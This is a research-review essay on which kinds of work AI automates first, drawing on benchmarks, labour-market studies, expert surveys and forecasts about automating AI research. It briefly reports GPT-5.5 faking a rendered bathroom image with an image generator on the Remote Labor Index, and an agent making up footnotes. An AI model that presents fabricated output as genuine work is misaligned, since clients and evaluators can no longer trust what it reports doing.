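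These results fit the argument that AI masters easily checked work early. But the models found the local smoothing proof a day before it was formalized in Lean, so the result doesn't show how much formal checking contributed to their skill.

Translating a long proof into the proof-checking language Lean used to take people years. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with five years of funding. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's new model formalised the proof in 30 hours. If this becomes routine, mathematicians will be able to check almost any written proof automatically. AI researchers have no similar check, because the only reliable way to test a new training method is still to train a model with it.

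Mathematics may be automated before AI research. Proofs need no experiments, and mathematicians have already written down many precise questions they want answered, while an AI lab has to work out its own. High pay can't explain this order, since most university mathematicians earn a small fraction of what frontier labs pay. But solving conjectures doesn't show how well AI can choose which questions to ask.

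AI has greatly accelerated mathematics without first causing several disruptive waves of job automation. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett had expected society to go through those waves before AI greatly accelerated science.

### Translation, customer support and freelance writing

Machine translation was taking work from people long before chatbots. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared American regions where people adopted Google Translate at different rates. They estimated that without it, the US would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, notes that the number of translators still rose, probably because the economy was growing.

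The engineers who built machine translation systems often couldn't read the languages involved, so inside knowledge of the job was evidently not essential. They had data instead, because parliaments and international bodies publish the same text in several languages. They lacked a reliable automatic check, because a program can compare a translation with a reference version, but a sentence can have many good translations.

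Machine translation costs so little that translators' modest pay didn't protect them. If a 2,000-word text takes 3,000 tokens to read and another 3,000 to translate, Claude Fable 5.2 would do it for about 14 cents at Anthropic's list price, not counting any reasoning tokens. A translator who charges an assumed 10 cents a word would ask for $200. A client could pay somebody $50 to correct the machine translation and still save almost three-quarters of the translator's price.

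Freelance writers lost work within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment*, found that writers and others in exposed occupations on the freelance platform Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that job advertisements on a large platform fell by about 30% for writing and about 21% for software and web development, compared with less exposed work.

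At the time, ChatGPT wrote worse than a good freelancer. But a client can read a product description in a minute, and a dull one does little harm. In the cost condition, the cost of checking (k) was therefore low, even though a person had to do it, and so was the cost of failures.

*Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in a hopeful account, though their findings are consistent with demand for routine copywriting falling while other freelance work grows.

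In customer support, AI first helped people and then began to replace some of them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents and found that suggestions from an AI model raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. In February 2024 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents after one month. The next year its chief executive said that quality had suffered, and the company started hiring people for support again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the plan.

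A company can switch to a support bot quickly partly because its customers do much of the checking. They notice wrong answers and call again, which costs the company little at first. Some firms later reversed the switch, which suggests they handed over the work before AI could do it well enough. Early adoption is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do the work in customer support than in mathematics, where a bad proof fails.

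These three jobs suggest that work doesn't need high pay or an automatic score to be automated early. Pay may still matter for work that needs the best models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI's effects will become even more uneven, and argues that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. AI research easily justifies that price.

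### Software compared with other computer work

To find out whether AI is better at software than at other desk work, researchers have to give the same models tasks from many occupations. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compared the AI's output with a professional's without knowing which was which.

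According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched professionals on the GDPval test soon after it came out, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. Somebody else has already decided what to make and collected the files needed.

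Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sets a harder standard. It tests AI agents on 240 real projects from Upwork freelancers, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The test leaves out physical work and work that requires talking to the client.

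When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. On Scale Labs' later ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 21.25%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own comparison in November, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, or about 99.

This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves quickly only where a computer can score the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI agent, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, and catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right software. Labs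 could still have used rougher scores in training, or the skills may have carried over from other work.

Cost is another obstacle for some of these projects. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects and had a budget of up to $150 for each. If it used the whole budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, while freelancers charged an average of $633. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360, not including the cost of checking the work.

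In one model's scores, software looks far ahead on some tests but not on others. The table adds results from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). Both companies test models on professional work.

| Test | Kind of work | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Changes to open-source programs | 99.1% |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | 68.6% |
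| Real-SWE | Changes to companies' private programs | 38.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% |

The model did better on tasks in banking, law and consulting than on private company code. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and the tests differ in difficulty and grading, so this doesn't show that legal work will be automated before programming. But the gap between 99.1% and 17.9% exaggerates software's lead. On FrontierCode, which grades code by a maintainer's standards, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, not far above its 41.3% on freelance projects.

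*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly broad pattern. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's output on over 6,000 text tasks. AI mostly improved across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, AI may master other occupations soon after the first.

AI can still struggle with computer tasks that depend on visual interfaces. In early 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked agents to copy an article from Google Docs into the newsletter service Substack and onto Epoch's website, a routine job that takes him about two hours. One agent struggled to copy the text, and another made up the footnotes. Ho cites METR's finding that the tasks agents can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than in METR's headline results. AI researchers can do most of their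 work through code and text, so automating that work would mostly avoid this weakness.

### What employment figures add

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. Employers mostly held back on hiring rather than laying people off, and the report gives AI as a possible cause.

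But April 2023 was less than six months after ChatGPT's release and almost two years before Claude Code's, so AI can hardly explain the start of the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million is also based on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) has more detailed evidence from the payroll company ADP. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers fared much better. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers that age fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for changes at each company, so the decline is unlikely to have come only from a few struggling firms. A 2022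 tax change may also have reduced developer jobs, because it made software development more expensive for American companies.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no such effect in Denmark. The study covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development and customer support, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Both studies mostly cover the period before capable agents, and an average can hide losses among the youngest workers.

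An occupation can also keep growing while machines take over much of its work. Todd gives the example of cash machines, which helped reduce the number of tellers per American bank branch from 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades before online banking reversed the trend. The number of radiologists has also grown. If automation were judged by falling employment, AI research would be among the last occupations to be automated, since labs are still hiring quickly while AI writes most of their code.

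### Which features the early cases share

In the table, "yes" always favours early automation. The scores are rough judgements, and "AI companies" includes the companies that developed self-driving cars.

| Work | Digital | Automatic check | AI companies know it | AI companies want it | High pay | Few obstacles | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | AI settles famous open problems |
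| Programming | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI writes most code at leading labs |
| Translation | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Mostly | AI does much routine work |
| Customer support | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Mostly | AI handles many chats, with some reversals |
| Routine writing | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Freelancers lost work from 2023 |
| Design and video | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mixed, but improving fast |
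| Radiology | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Doctors still read almost every scan |
| Driving taxis | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | People still do nearly all of it |
| AI research and engineering | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI does much of the engineering, while people direct it |

In these cases, the best predictors of early automation are that the work is digital and that few obstacles stand in the way. All five of the early cases listed above design and video meet both conditions, while radiology and driving fail at least one. Pay and companies' enthusiasm predict almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Labs therefore had much more reason to automate software, yet freelance writers lost work at least as early as software engineers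 did.

Whether work can be checked automatically seems to matter more for how much of it AI can take over than for how soon AI starts. In mathematics and programming, where many results can be checked automatically, AI has surpassed the best mathematicians and carries out large software projects. In translation, customer support and writing, which are harder to check, AI took over the routine work first, and some companies had to bring people back. Full automation of AI research requires AI to take over all of the work, so weak checks on research decisions could still hold it back, even though agents arrived early.

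Design and video also have few obstacles, but AI was slower to produce acceptable work there. One likely reason is that the early cases consist mostly of text, which would also make AI research easier to automate. However, AI also affected some illustrators early, and its first successes on the Remote Labor Index included logos and sound effects.

AI research stands out most in inside knowledge, incentives and pay, the columns that predict least in this table. Like AI research, much office work is digital and lacks obstacles. The comparison is therefore better evidence that AI research will be automated early than that it will be automated first.

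Eight other kinds of work are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially since several of the features tend to occur together. Programming scores well on all six, so it can't show which one mattered. The last column also mixes solved problems, lost contracts and test scores, because nobody has measured the same thing in every occupation. The importance of text is easy to notice in hindsight. A fairer test would be to score jobs that AI has not yet taken over, such as bookkeeping, legal drafting and video editing, and then see which ones it takes over next.

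## What researchers and forecasters expect

In surveys between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers expected machines to be able to drive trucks, sell in shops and perform surgery long before they could do AI research. In 2026, Chan, Winter and their co-authors thought AI might well automate AI research before most other work. AI had improved greatly in between, but the two groups were also made up of different people and compared AI research with different jobs.

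### Four jobs in three surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of authors at two leading machine learning conferences, which received 352 replies, a 21% response rate. The research group AI Impacts asked a new sample almost the same questions for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and received 738 replies. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), added four more conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies.

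Some respondents estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people. They were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so their estimates should not reflect obstacles such as the payment rules that keep radiologists reading scans.

Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50%.

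| Job | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | Almost none |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2035 or slightly earlier | 3 years earlier |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 6 years earlier |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents had studied | After surgeon, but before 2116 | 22 years earlier |

The 2023 dates are approximate because the paper shows them only on a chart, between other milestones with known dates. The last column covers only respondents who named years. The 22-year change for AI researchers could be anywhere from 9 to 35 years.

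In every survey, respondents expected AI research to be automated last of the four jobs. But it was the only one they expected sooner in 2023 than in 2016. They had become less optimistic about the other three, and some of that change had happened by 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the median chance of automation within 50 years fell from 95% to 90% for truck driving and from 91.5% to 80% for retail sales, according to HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023). For surgeons it stayed at about 50%.

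Respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common group of answers was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56 and management with 49. AI research belongs to the top group, but so do programming and mathematics, and the 91 answers came from only about 12% of the people who answered the questions on jobs. The survey had also just asked about AI researchers, which may have made respondents think of similar jobs.

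Automating AI research would let AI automate everything else, which is a reason to expect other jobs to be automated soon after AI research rather than before it.

### How the wording moved the dates

The table gives median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. The two wordings produced different forecasts, although they should have produced the same one.

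| Job | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |

Researchers asked for the year by which AI research would have a 50% chance of being automated typically named one 50 years away, while those asked for the probability of automation within 50 years typically said 10%. The wording did not change the date for truck drivers, since both groups gave a 50% chance of automation within ten years. The wording therefore had the largest effect for the job that respondents expected to be automated last.

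Describing the work as jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. In an earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that questions about occupations may have made people think of physical work or, despite the instructions, of adoption. The question about AI researchers also asked about an occupation, so its date is probably too late for the same reason.

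Respondents in 2016 ranked the four jobs in the same order under both wordings, so the surveys are better evidence of the order researchers expected than of the dates. But the answers from 2016 respondents who had studied in Asia were contradictory even on order. They expected AI to be able to do every job in 2120 but AI research, which is itself a job, only in 2125.

### How the expected order has held up

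Some of the surveys' other predictions can now be checked. In 2016 the median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and AI to write simple Python programs by about 2024. OpenAI's Codex was already writing short functions in 2021. In 2023 researchers still predicted a future date for the laundry robot.

Respondents to the 2023 survey made a similar mistake. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the wiring in a new house by 2040, carry out a machine learning study and write a publishable paper about it by 2042, and solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, while electricians still wire houses by hand. One early success doesn't prove that a forecast with 50% odds was unreasonable, but in both surveys researchers' dates were too early for physical work and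 too late for work with symbols.

The other three jobs in the surveys all involve physical work, so respondents' forecasts for AI research are probably too late relative to their forecasts for those jobs. The surveys didn't ask when AI could replace accountants or lawyers, so they don't establish how AI research compares with other desk jobs. But researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to handle telephone banking by about 2024, so they expected at least some office work to be automated much earlier than their own.

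AI researchers may also overestimate how special their job is. They know how many small decisions it involves, but they see a salesperson's job mostly from the customer's side. But they may be right about what makes research hard, since agents still do worst at choosing what to work on.

Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would match people at everything, and the survey took a median of about 16 minutes to complete. People who worked in industry were less likely to take part. The survey closed 16 months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so its respondents had seen good chatbots but few useful agents. Owen notes that individual forecasts in this survey ranged from years to centuries, and that there was more agreement that AI research is among the harder jobs to automate.

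### Engineering first, in two sets of interviews

In interviews Owen published in August 2024, all eight AI researchers expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They thought the hardest parts were setting a research direction and working out what a result means. They disagreed about other tasks, such as making a system faster or organising training across many chips.

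So far, automation has largely followed this order. Agents do much of the engineering at frontier labs, while people still choose the direction. But the more cautious interviewees underestimated the pace. One called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit, but most estimates from 2026, though rough, exceed it. Interviewees were also divided about making programs faster, which has become one of the things agents do best.

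Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 17 of whom described a path from coding to AI research in which AI first speeds up researchers' programming, then handles parts of projects by itself, and finally runs whole cycles of research. One frontier lab researcher thought that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". Later tests suggest that this view is too simple, because models that write excellent code still have trouble judging research proposals.

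The sample wasn't typical of AI researchers. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on topics such as self-improving AI, eight through related conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations and contacts made through a training programme for AI safety researchers. Most had therefore already shown an interest in the subject, and people who thought the idea was silly may have been less likely to accept the invitation. Seventeen out of 25 is good evidence that the path was familiar to such people, but weak evidence that most AI researchers believed in it.

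Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier labs, and nine were academics, five of them PhD students. The academics were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth. Their scepticism was about what happens after automation, so it doesn't show that they expected AI research to be automated later than other jobs.

Lab staff can see unreleased models and how colleagues use them, so they may know more than academics about what agents can do. They also have a financial interest in their employers' success, which may make them too optimistic. Academics may have the opposite bias, since PhD students have good reason to hope that research will still need people in ten years. Each group is also so small that a few people with strong opinions could explain the split.

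Both sets of interviews support the view that AI will take over engineering before research judgement. Neither compared AI research with accounting or nursing, so they offer little evidence on whether it will be automated before other occupations.

### Dates from 2026

The best-known forecasts from 2026 give much earlier dates than the surveys. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI R&D will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is less ambitious because it allows for human supervision. Clark's forecast is only about when AI research will be automated, so it could be right even if AI took over bookkeeping and translation first, in 2027.

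Clark's company, Anthropic, would benefit if investors believed his forecast, but the forecast could also hurt Anthropic by encouraging governments to regulate it, so it's unclear whether he has an incentive to exaggerate. A better reason for caution is that Clark himself has doubts about AI's ability to come up with research ideas, which it would need to do AI R&D without people.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His new forecast puts AI research ahead of whichever fields come last, but only by about two years, and many other fields could still come before AI research.

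AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind, but solving problems that mathematicians had already stated is weak evidence that AI can run a research programme.

Ege Erdil still expects automation to take longer. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 AI would rapidly improve itself, in an intelligence explosion, and become better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

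Erdil had also argued in 2025 that much ordinary work would be automated before research, but his date of 2040 doesn't depend on that order. Someone could accept 2040 and still expect AI research to be automated several years before most other jobs, or share Clark's confidence about 2028 and expect much other computer work to be automated first.
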